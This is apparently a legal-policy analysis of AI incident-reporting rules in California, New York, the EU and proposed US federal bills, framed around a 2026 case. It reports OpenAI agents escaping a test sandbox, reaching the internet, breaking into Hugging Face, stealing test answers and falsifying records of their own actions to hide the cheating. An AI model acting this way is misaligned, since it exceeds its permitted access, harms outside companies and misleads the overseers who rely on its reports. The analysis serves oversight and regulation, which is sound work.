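Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were the cause.

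OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. Security staff repaired it, but the leaders handling the problem did not grasp the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were accessing the internet again.

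### California's deception clause

Nobody has reported an injury or a theft of model weights, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits this clause into three elements and concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same clause, so the result would be the same under them once they take effect.

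Under this requirement, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But the agents may simply have used every means they had, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything.

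The August inquiry partly answered that question. Some agents falsified records of their own actions to disguise the cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. SB 53 refers to deceptive techniques and does not mention motives, so the falsified records may be enough. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws and used deception only to protect their test scores.

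The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met.

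Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and cost little, which falls far short of mass death or $1 billion in damage. An official could respond by citing OpenAI, which in August called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But stealing test answers is weak evidence of a risk on that scale.

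All three elements have to be met. If a lawyer gave each a two-in-three chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be about 30 per cent. A developer that wanted to stay silent could therefore find a respectable legal opinion to support that choice.

California's officials agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The inquiry's findings about falsified records came out more than two weeks later. An office that has to decide so early, mostly from a company's public statements, can easily get the deception question wrong.

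Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the clause requires a report only if a model has deceived someone and become more dangerous, but officials need the report to find out whether either has happened. The state laws also require a report to contain little more than a date and a brief summary, so officials might not learn how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, or how long OpenAI took to notice the escape.

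### The same facts under the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would make a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Most people would call this incident a loss of control, because hundreds of agents spent days in places OpenAI had not allowed them to go, and staff did not start shutting down the test runs until 19 July.

But the bill does not define the term. OpenAI's August account describes the incident as a warning that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but does not say that this was one. Its lawyers could also argue that staff stopped the agents as soon as they noticed them. That argument is weak, because a company can't control agents it doesn't know are loose.

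The bill's clause on deception is almost identical to California's and raises the same doubts. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI has not said that they reached any model weights. If they had obtained weights, the company would have had to report that separately.

H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that makes capabilities reportable, fits the facts best. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, and the agents did both. To escape the duty, OpenAI would have to meet all three conditions of the bill's exemption for evaluations:

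- **The behaviour came solely from a test designed to elicit it.** This condition probably fails, because ExploitGym was not designed to make models attack a real company.
- **The model was not in production deployment.** The research model meets this condition. GPT-5.6 Sol probably doesn't, since OpenAI had already released it, though the company could argue that the copies under test were separate from the ones customers used.
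- **The behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment.** OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it used the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. That helps its case, but a behaviour that is 100 times rarer can still matter in a product with a billion users.

The bill's cyber capability clause would probably apply as well. The agents found flaws unknown to the software's makers and combined them to get into a working company's systems. OpenAI could object to AISI's Zero Energy result because nobody was defending that network, but Hugging Face had a security team. The near-miss clause might also apply, because that team, not OpenAI's safeguards, stopped the agents from going further.

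The most important difference is timing. H.R. 9477 makes unauthorised internet access reportable even if the model harms nobody, so what OpenAI's team saw in late May could have required a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether it did depends on whether one team's observation counts as the company's knowledge. Before testing resumed in July, an official could have asked whether the sandbox was secure, though a report might not have prevented anything.

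Neither bill could have applied in practice. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act only after OpenAI's announcement. Even if Congress had passed H.R. 9477 on the day Moran introduced it, 25 June, the Secretary of Commerce would have had until 22 December to define which developers and models it covered. That definition would also have had to be broad enough to include a research model that few people outside OpenAI knew about.

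In July, Moran also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order action against a dangerous model. Its draft generally excludes incidents during structured testing, so the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. A blanket exemption for testing makes little sense, because a test can lead to a break-in at another company.

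### Hugging Face's duty as the victim

Hugging Face was in much the same position as the shoe retailer, since an intruder had entered its systems and copied data. Its duty to notify anyone depended on what that data was. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It was still checking whether they had taken customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact anyone affected "as required".

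If the agents took only test answers and Hugging Face's own passwords, state breach laws probably required no notice, even though the agents had controlled some of the company's servers. If they took a dataset containing customers' names and card numbers, Hugging Face had to write to those customers. If the dataset contained only European users' email addresses, the company probably had to tell a regulator under the GDPR. In its August account, OpenAI mentioned "limited private data" and private evaluation data but did not say whether any of it was personal. Hugging Face's public announcement may therefore have been voluntary, as OpenAI's was.

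If the agents had copied a single table of customers' card details, Hugging Face would have had to notify every customer in the table. OpenAI, whose models did the copying, would still have had nothing to report under SB 53, because stolen card details are not a bodily injury. Breach laws depend on the type of data exposed and SB 53 depends mostly on the amount of harm, so a break-in that exposes no personal data and injures nobody can fall outside both.

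The rule that makes a hosting firm tell the retailer about a breach would help here. OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and it said it would notify the services' owners directly. The decision was voluntary. Under SB 53 and both federal bills, reports go to officials, and none of the three requires a developer to tell a company that the developer's model has broken into its systems.

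### Calls for stronger rules

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He had already argued in a statement accompanying OpenAI's announcement that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Ian Reynolds, who manages Hugging Face's AI policy, argued in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that standardised disclosure would help the whole industry withstand such attacks. The company's own experience supports this, because when it published its findings, it could not tell other companies which model to look out for.

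Eighteen days after Delangue's call, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information.

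This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover agents that break into OpenAI's own research cluster, or the model that filed visa applications on a government website, since that model compromised no confidential information. It might not cover the May warning signs either. OpenAI's proposal would fix the gap that had just embarrassed the company but require little disclosure of what happens inside its own network.

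Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, still welcomed the request, because many policymakers are surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53, which it backed only after the governor signed it. Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, was more cynical, observing that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

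State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his first AI safety bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. An auditor might have noticed the problems in May, but an annual audit could easily have missed them. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong.

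Newsom responded with executive action. In August he announced a programme to defend the state's critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). In September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). But a governor's order cannot change SB 53's list of reportable incidents, so the legislature would have to do it.

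In Congress, Lori Trahan warned that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include explicit guidelines for containing models during testing. He argued that the bill assumes developers will contain their models but doesn't specify how.

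Containment rules could also improve the reporting duty. If the law said that a model under test must not reach the internet, reaching it would break a specific rule, and nobody would need to argue over whether OpenAI had lost control. The developer would report the escape itself, before anyone knew whether the model had deceived its developer or what damage it could do.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as hacking and biology, and safety or security failures. They would reserve the narrow categories for more burdensome reports. The Hugging Face attack would qualify on all three grounds. But "unexpected" is hard to use in a statute, because a developer that expects its models to misbehave would have less to report.

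### The case for leaving the law alone

Some officials thought SB 53 had worked as intended. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair point about ordinary hacks, which the police and data breach laws already deal with, but it is less convincing when an AI company's own models carry out the hack.

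Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying the state can update it, and had promoted the law's annual review when he signed it (California Governor's Office, 2025). But that review does not have to cover the list of reportable incidents. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret it. Khanna still wants regulation, but thinks it should come from a federal AI safety institute.

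The best argument for voluntary disclosure is OpenAI's conduct after 19 July. It disclosed the incident publicly within two days of the alert, told law enforcement, and later published a long technical report. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, a step Greenblatt called "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI 15 days to send the state a much shorter report.

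Two facts weaken this argument. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI was explaining an incident the public knew about and the police might have traced. And OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation, which are among the things a regulator would most want to examine. Mission Local also reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

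California has since turned to more general laws. After serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also disputes that OpenAI's monitoring worked, stating that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. That conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline, in which its own alert came first.

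The lawsuit shows that a state can pursue a developer even when no reporting law covers the incident. But according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta filed it four months after the attack and accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. A court may eventually establish what OpenAI knew in May, but too late to help anyone decide whether testing should resume in July.

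## Deciding when the clock starts and how long it runs

The AI laws and bills give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to file a first report, but the due date can depend more on which event starts the clock than on how long it runs. A developer with seven days from the first credible sign of danger may have to report sooner than one with three days from a confirmed finding. The starting point is also harder to identify for a dangerous capability than for a data breach, because evidence of the capability usually builds up over several rounds of testing.

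### What it means to discover something

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The reporting clause does not define "discovering", so a developer could start the clock when an engineer first saw something odd, or at the meeting where managers accepted the engineer's explanation.

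H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill with a capability trigger, starts the clock when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. A company can't wait for certainty, but it can argue that its staff only suspected something and didn't believe it. The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for this argument because its clock starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". An official would need to show only that the company had the facts and that a sensible person would have drawn the conclusion. The official can usually use documents to prove which facts the company had, which is much easier than proving what its staff believed.

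New York's law uses two starting points for its 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the original bill in December 2025 described a deadline of 72 hours after a developer had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a developer could have delayed the deadline by putting off its determination. The later text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds a second 72-hour period that starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

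But the legislature joined the two periods with "or" and did not say which applies if they end on different days. A developer that learned the facts on Monday and made its determination nine days later could claim the later deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the law as using a reasonable-belief standard, which is presumably what legislators wanted. Adding "whichever is earlier" would resolve the ambiguity.

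European rules give companies slightly longer to look into a problem before the clock starts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and connected devices, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware of a problem once it has made an initial assessment and has a reasonable degree of certainty, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin considers this trigger consistent with the one for data breaches under the GDPR.

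### Evidence that builds up over repeated tests

The shoe retailer can discover a breach by reading one line in a server log. Evidence of a capability is rarely so clear. Suppose evaluators give a model ten attempts at attacking a replica of a water plant's control system, and it succeeds once. That result is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the model then succeeds in six of 40 more attempts, the range narrows to about 6 to 27 per cent.

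At first, the success rate matters less than whether the success was genuine. The model may have exploited a mistake in the test, or a setup error may have given it a head start, as happened in AISI's Zero Energy network. Once staff have checked the record of the attempt and ruled out such errors, a single success shows that the model can sometimes carry out the attack. That is enough to justify a first report, and the developer can measure the success rate afterwards.

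A developer also controls how quickly it gathers evidence, because it can schedule the second test for tomorrow or for next month. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced the same problem with hazardous products. Its rules generally give a company ten working days to investigate, after which the commission assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. An AI law could set a similar limit, with extensions for tests that need more time.

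Officials also need dates to judge whether a report was late. H.R. 9477 would require each report to include the date or approximate period of discovery, and an approximate period suits a capability well. The EU's new platform for CRA reports has no such field yet for exploited software flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide. Manufacturers therefore have to prove from their own records when they became aware of a flaw. An AI reporting form should have fields for the dates of the first suspicious result, the check for errors and any replication. Officials could then work out the deadline however a court interpreted "discovery".

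### Whose knowledge counts

One team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the two federal bills all start the clock when the "developer" learns something, but their reporting clauses don't specify which employees' knowledge counts. If the team saw the problem on 28 May and its knowledge counted as OpenAI's, a report under H.R. 9477 would have been due on 4 June. If OpenAI knew nothing until the alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 26 July, about two weeks after the attack.

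The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as having information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The commission normally allows up to five working days for the information to reach whoever is responsible for reporting. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would be treated as knowing what an evaluator learned from a hacking test, but might not be treated as knowing what a help-desk worker read in a confusing email.

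The email might come from the water engineer who found a capability that the developer's tests had missed. South Dakota's breach law starts the clock when a company discovers a breach or receives notice of one. Applying that rule to every message from a stranger would be too strict for AI developers, since many such messages will be vague or wrong. Under the CRA, a manufacturer whose product contains someone else's faulty component has to report once it confirms that its own product is affected, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. This protects companies from having to report rumours, but it also lets a company avoid reporting by never checking.

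*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A standard form would leave a dated record. If it also asked for the model's version and the steps to reproduce the flaw, the developer's staff could test the claim immediately. A legislature could then start the clock when the developer reproduces the flaw or ten days after it receives a complete form, whichever is earlier.

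The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also commits companies that sign it to look for evidence of serious incidents in outside sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers. The companies agree to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents, too. California and New York let members of the public report directly to the state, but their laws require officials to review developers' reports and only allow them to review the public's. The engineer's report could therefore go unread, and the developer, which never received it, would have no deadline to meet.

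### The deadlines compared

| Law, bill or code | What starts the clock | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a breach | 72 hours, to the regulator | Further details in stages if necessary |
| US state breach laws | Discovery in some states, a determination in others | Often 30 to 60 days, to customers (45 in Alabama, 60 in South Dakota); some states set no number | Varies |
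| SB 53 | Discovering an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
| RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Optional |
| FRONTIER Act | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Amendments "as necessary" |
| H.R. 9477 | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days, or less if the Secretary of Commerce decides; faster for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Required when there is important new information |
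| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reasonable certainty after an initial assessment | 24 hours | Fuller notice at 72 hours, then a final report |

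The Code gives developers less time to report a cybersecurity breach than a death, perhaps because other companies can still protect themselves from an attack that is spreading. Three of the Code's four reporting deadlines match those in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software.

Under Article 73, a company must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This rule is useful because a developer that finds an alignment failure may want to retrain the model straight away, which could destroy the evidence. The developer should be free to switch the model off, but should keep a copy of the version that failed.

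The 24-hour deadlines in the table would rarely apply to a capability finding. A model that could attack a water plant poses no imminent risk of death, in the ordinary sense of "imminent", unless somebody seems about to use it. H.R. 9477's category of "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm" is wider, because it could include a stolen model that is emptying bank accounts. The bill sets a faster deadline for this category but leaves its length to the Secretary.

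### A finding confirmed on the ninth day

Suppose that a model first breaks into the replica water plant on Monday 1 February 2027 (day 0). A second team repeats the result on Friday 5 February (day 4), and the developer's safety committee confirms it on Wednesday 10 February (day 9). The clock starts on day 0 if "discovery" means the first break-in, or on day 9 if it means the committee's confirmation. To compare only the deadlines, we assume that all the rules cover this finding, although most don't.

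| Time allowed | Due under the early reading | Due under the late reading |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (CRA early warning; American rules on imminent danger) | 2 February (day 1) | 11 February (day 10) |
| 2 days (EU Code, critical infrastructure) | 3 February (day 2) | 12 February (day 11) |
| 72 hours (GDPR, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act, CRA fuller notice) | 4 February (day 3) | 13 February (day 12) |
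| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 6 February (day 5) | 15 February (day 14) |
| 7 days (H.R. 9477) | 8 February (day 7) | 17 February (day 16) |
| 10 days (EU Code, death) | 11 February (day 10) | 20 February (day 19) |
| 15 days (SB 53; EU Code, other serious harm) | 16 February (day 15) | 25 February (day 24) |
| 30 days (stricter state breach laws) | 3 March (day 30) | 12 March (day 39) |
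| 60 days (more lenient state breach laws) | 2 April (day 60) | 11 April (day 69) |

The choice of reading moves every deadline by nine days, while choosing between a 72-hour law and a seven-day law moves them by only four. Under the early reading, H.R. 9477's seven-day report would be due on day 7, five days before a 72-hour report under the late reading. But the early reading would also make a 72-hour report due the day before anyone has replicated the result.

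In this example, "reasonable belief" probably begins on day 4, when a second team gets the same result. A 72-hour report would then be due on day 7 (8 February), two days before the committee confirms the finding. If the clock started only with a formal determination and the committee put off its meeting until day 30, the report would not be due until day 33.

### Whether short deadlines help

The evidence from breach laws is thin. Kesari's result on fixed deadlines conflicts with Sullivan and Maniff's. Both studies measured identity theft, so neither shows directly whether deadlines made notices faster or less accurate.

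A short deadline does little if a company doesn't accept that it has anything to report. Shimano waited years to report its cranksets despite a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the EU's rules cover may be part of the reason. If so, a clearer definition would have done more to get that incident reported than a shorter deadline.

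Short deadlines may encourage unnecessary and incomplete reports. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR's 72-hour rule took effect, the UK's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said his office was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to his staff, that they didn't need to report. He also complained of incomplete reports. The law was new and the fines were large, so the deadline may not have been the main cause.

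Even a conscientious developer will sometimes know very little after three days. OpenAI could say on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but the evidence that some agents had falsified their records became public only in late August. If the law had required a single complete report, OpenAI would have had to file it too early to mention the falsification or too late to help other companies.

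### Reporting in stages

The CRA avoids this choice by asking for three reports. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the sequence for a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident or of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product:

1. **Early warning, within 24 hours.** The manufacturer doesn't need a complete analysis. It can simply indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and list the EU countries where the product is available, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.
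2. **Fuller notice, within 72 hours of becoming aware.** This adds the manufacturer's initial assessment.
3. **Final report.** For an exploited flaw, this is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notice.

The CRA reporting system is too new for anyone to know how well it works. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform can't yet receive data directly from their software. Manual entry is tolerable for a few serious findings but would be a poor way to collect thousands of minor alignment failures.

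An AI law could copy the stages, but it would need a different trigger. The CRA requires manufacturers to report a flaw only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it, as ComplexDiscovery notes, so a manufacturer that finds the flaw first has no duty to report it. The final report would also need a different deadline. A software company can usually fix a flaw, but a developer may never remove a capability, so a report due only after a fix might never be filed. A fixed deadline would work better, followed by updates every four weeks while the danger remained unresolved, as in the EU Code.

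In the water-plant example, if the clock started with the replication, the CRA's early warning would be due on Saturday 6 February. In it, the developer would name the model, describe the capability in a sentence or two and state who had access. On Monday 8 February, it would explain how it had tested the model and what safeguards were in place. By 8 March, it would have to report the success rate, the cost of an attack and whether the safeguards had held up in further tests. If the model were still confined to a small research team, there would be little reason to make staff write the first notice over a weekend, and 72 hours would be enough. A 24-hour deadline makes more sense for a model the public can already use.

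The American state laws require only the first of these reports. A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report in California or New York, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up. New York will therefore require a report within three days, when the developer may know very little, and leave any updates voluntary. H.R. 9477 comes closest to the European approach. It would require supplementary reports and direct the Secretary to write rules that let developers report before they have all the facts.

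### What to leave for periodic reports

Some information doesn't need an urgent notice. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk, for example, are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule" in writing, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York and the FRONTIER Act also allow other schedules, but only if officials agree.

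If the water-plant developer's next quarterly summary were due on 31 March, officials would learn of the finding 49 days after the committee confirmed it. The EU Code requires companies to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. But companies have "a reasonable amount of time" to complete an early update, and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. A developer could spend weeks on the update without clearly breaking the Code.

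The Institute for Law & AI proposes both scheduled and urgent reports for California, where the governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. Large developers would report every quarter on each type of catastrophic risk, including any conclusion that a model had reached a dangerous capability or was likely to. They would also have 24 hours to tell the state when a risk "substantially exceeds" the level they last reported. The quarterly reports would give officials advance warning, which none of the event triggers does. The 24-hour rule depends on the kind of subjective judgement the institute criticises in SB 53's deception clause, so it would work better with specific triggers, such as the first verified success at a listed type of attack.

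An individual notice suits a new dangerous capability, the failure of an important safeguard, or a model's entry into an outside system, because somebody may be able to act immediately. Quarterly reports suit slower changes, such as a success rate that rises from two attempts in 50 to five. They are also the best place for tests that found nothing. If developers reported only dangerous findings, an official who heard nothing from a company could not tell whether it had found its models safe or had not tested them.

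A quarterly list of tests with their dates would also help officials check the urgent notices. If the list showed a successful attack on 1 February but the developer's notice gave 10 February as the date of discovery, an official could ask the developer to explain the nine-day gap.

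## Deciding who receives the notice and what they do with it

A notice about a dangerous capability is most useful to people who can reduce the danger, and many of them work outside government. If a model can attack water-treatment plants, the companies that make the plants' software can fix that software. An official who receives the report may be able to do little except warn those companies, yet SB 53 and the two federal bills do not require the official to warn anyone outside government. A better law would name one office to receive every report, require it to warn whoever can act, and let it restrict a model when nothing else would work in time.

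### Where the reports go

| Law or bill | Ordinary reports | Reports of imminent danger | Who else may see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | The legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A law enforcement agency | State attorneys general who opt in |
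| H.R. 9477 | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, on a faster deadline | Ten congressional leaders and other federal agencies |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office | National authorities, where appropriate |

California could stop receiving reports without changing its statute. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's own, even if the federal rule doesn't provide for any reports to California. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule. If Congress passed H.R. 9477 and California designated it, developers could report only to the Secretary of Commerce, which would reduce their paperwork. The Secretary could share the reports with other agencies, but the bill adopts a definition of "agency" that covers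 only federal ones.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and large developers' summaries of internal-use risk. Those who opted in could also sue a developer that failed to report, unless the U.S. Attorney General had already sued over the same violation. Because the Act would bar states from creating new reporting duties, opting in would become a state's main way of learning about incidents. But an attorney general's office is set up to bring lawsuits, and the bill does not specify whether the office could pass an urgent report to the state's emergency office.

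### What each recipient could do

A state emergency office is good at warning local services. Cal OES runs its AI reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also offers public bodies free membership in a national network for sharing information about cyber threats. Cal OES can use that network to warn a publicly owned water district, but it has no power under SB 53 to make the developer change or withdraw the model.

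The Commerce Department has more technical expertise. Staff at its AI standards centre, CAISI (formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute), could rerun a developer's test to check the result. But Commerce also exists to promote American business. A report that might delay a leading company's product would bring those two jobs into conflict.

The FRONTIER Act would send the most urgent reports to law enforcement first. A developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. The agency would need jurisdiction over the incident but could probably be a local police department with no AI specialists. Police can do a lot when there is somebody to arrest, such as a thief who has copied a model's weights or a user who has asked for help poisoning a reservoir, but much less about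 a dangerous test result. Drafters should require the developer to tell the technical office at the same time.

H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill with a capability trigger, would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report that involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. These leaders can question an official who has ignored a report, provide money or change the law. The ten are the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the minority leaders of both chambers and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. If one party controlled both chambers, eight of the ten would belong to it, because the bill leaves out the senior minority member of each committee.

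The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The Secretary would have 30 days to tell the congressional leaders about a supplementary report, but no duty to tell them about an ordinary first report. They could therefore receive an update without having been told about the original report.

The EU's AI Office is backed by wider powers than any other office that already receives reports. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers cover only the EU market, so someone in another country could still use a withdrawn model to attack a European water plant.

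The makers of vulnerable software can fix the flaws that create the danger, but they need more detail than anyone else. A congressional leader only needs to know that a model has found serious flaws in water-plant software, while the engineer who repairs them needs to know exactly where they are.

Other developers can test their own models for the reported ability and strengthen their safeguards. Most people can do nothing with a single notice, but researchers can find patterns in a large collection. Gailmard and colleagues note that researchers have searched the Food and Drug Administration's public database of side effects for early signs of harmful drug interactions. AI researchers will have much less to work with, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide only for annual summaries that do not identify companies.

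### Giving each recipient a different part of the report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different categories of information in a developer's reports to different recipients. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal gives some idea of what a large developer might accept.

- **Development and deployment.** This covers training methods, computing power, data and planned uses. Only the government would receive it, because competitors could exploit it.
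- **Risks and harms.** This covers evaluation results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The government, other participating developers and independent experts would receive it.
- **Mitigations.** This covers safeguards, security standards and monitoring, including measures that failed. The same three groups would receive it.

The developer of the water-plant model would tell its rivals that the model could find and combine flaws in control software, and describe the test that revealed this. It would tell only the government how it had trained the model. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories of information overlap. For example, a new method of making a model obey its developer is both a safeguard that rivals should copy and a valuable trade secret.

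Officials who received the report could consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the developer for more information, arrange further tests or recommend changes to the rules. Independent experts would advise the officials on what developers should report. An office with few biologists could rely on outside biologists if they could keep the information secure.

Developers would receive other companies' information only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and it gives companies a reason to join a voluntary system. They also suggest that each company pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as it reports in good faith.

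But reciprocity denies warnings to companies that may badly need them. A small developer about to publish its model's weights might never learn that a rival had found a dangerous ability in a similar model. If reporting were compulsory, officials would no longer need to reward participation with warnings, and could send a basic warning to every developer whose model might have the same ability.

Kolt and colleagues set four conditions for a government recipient. It must be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them with adequate staff and legal authority, and decide impartially. Few offices meet all four. Cal OES has little authority over developers, and Commerce's duty to promote business raises doubts about its impartiality.

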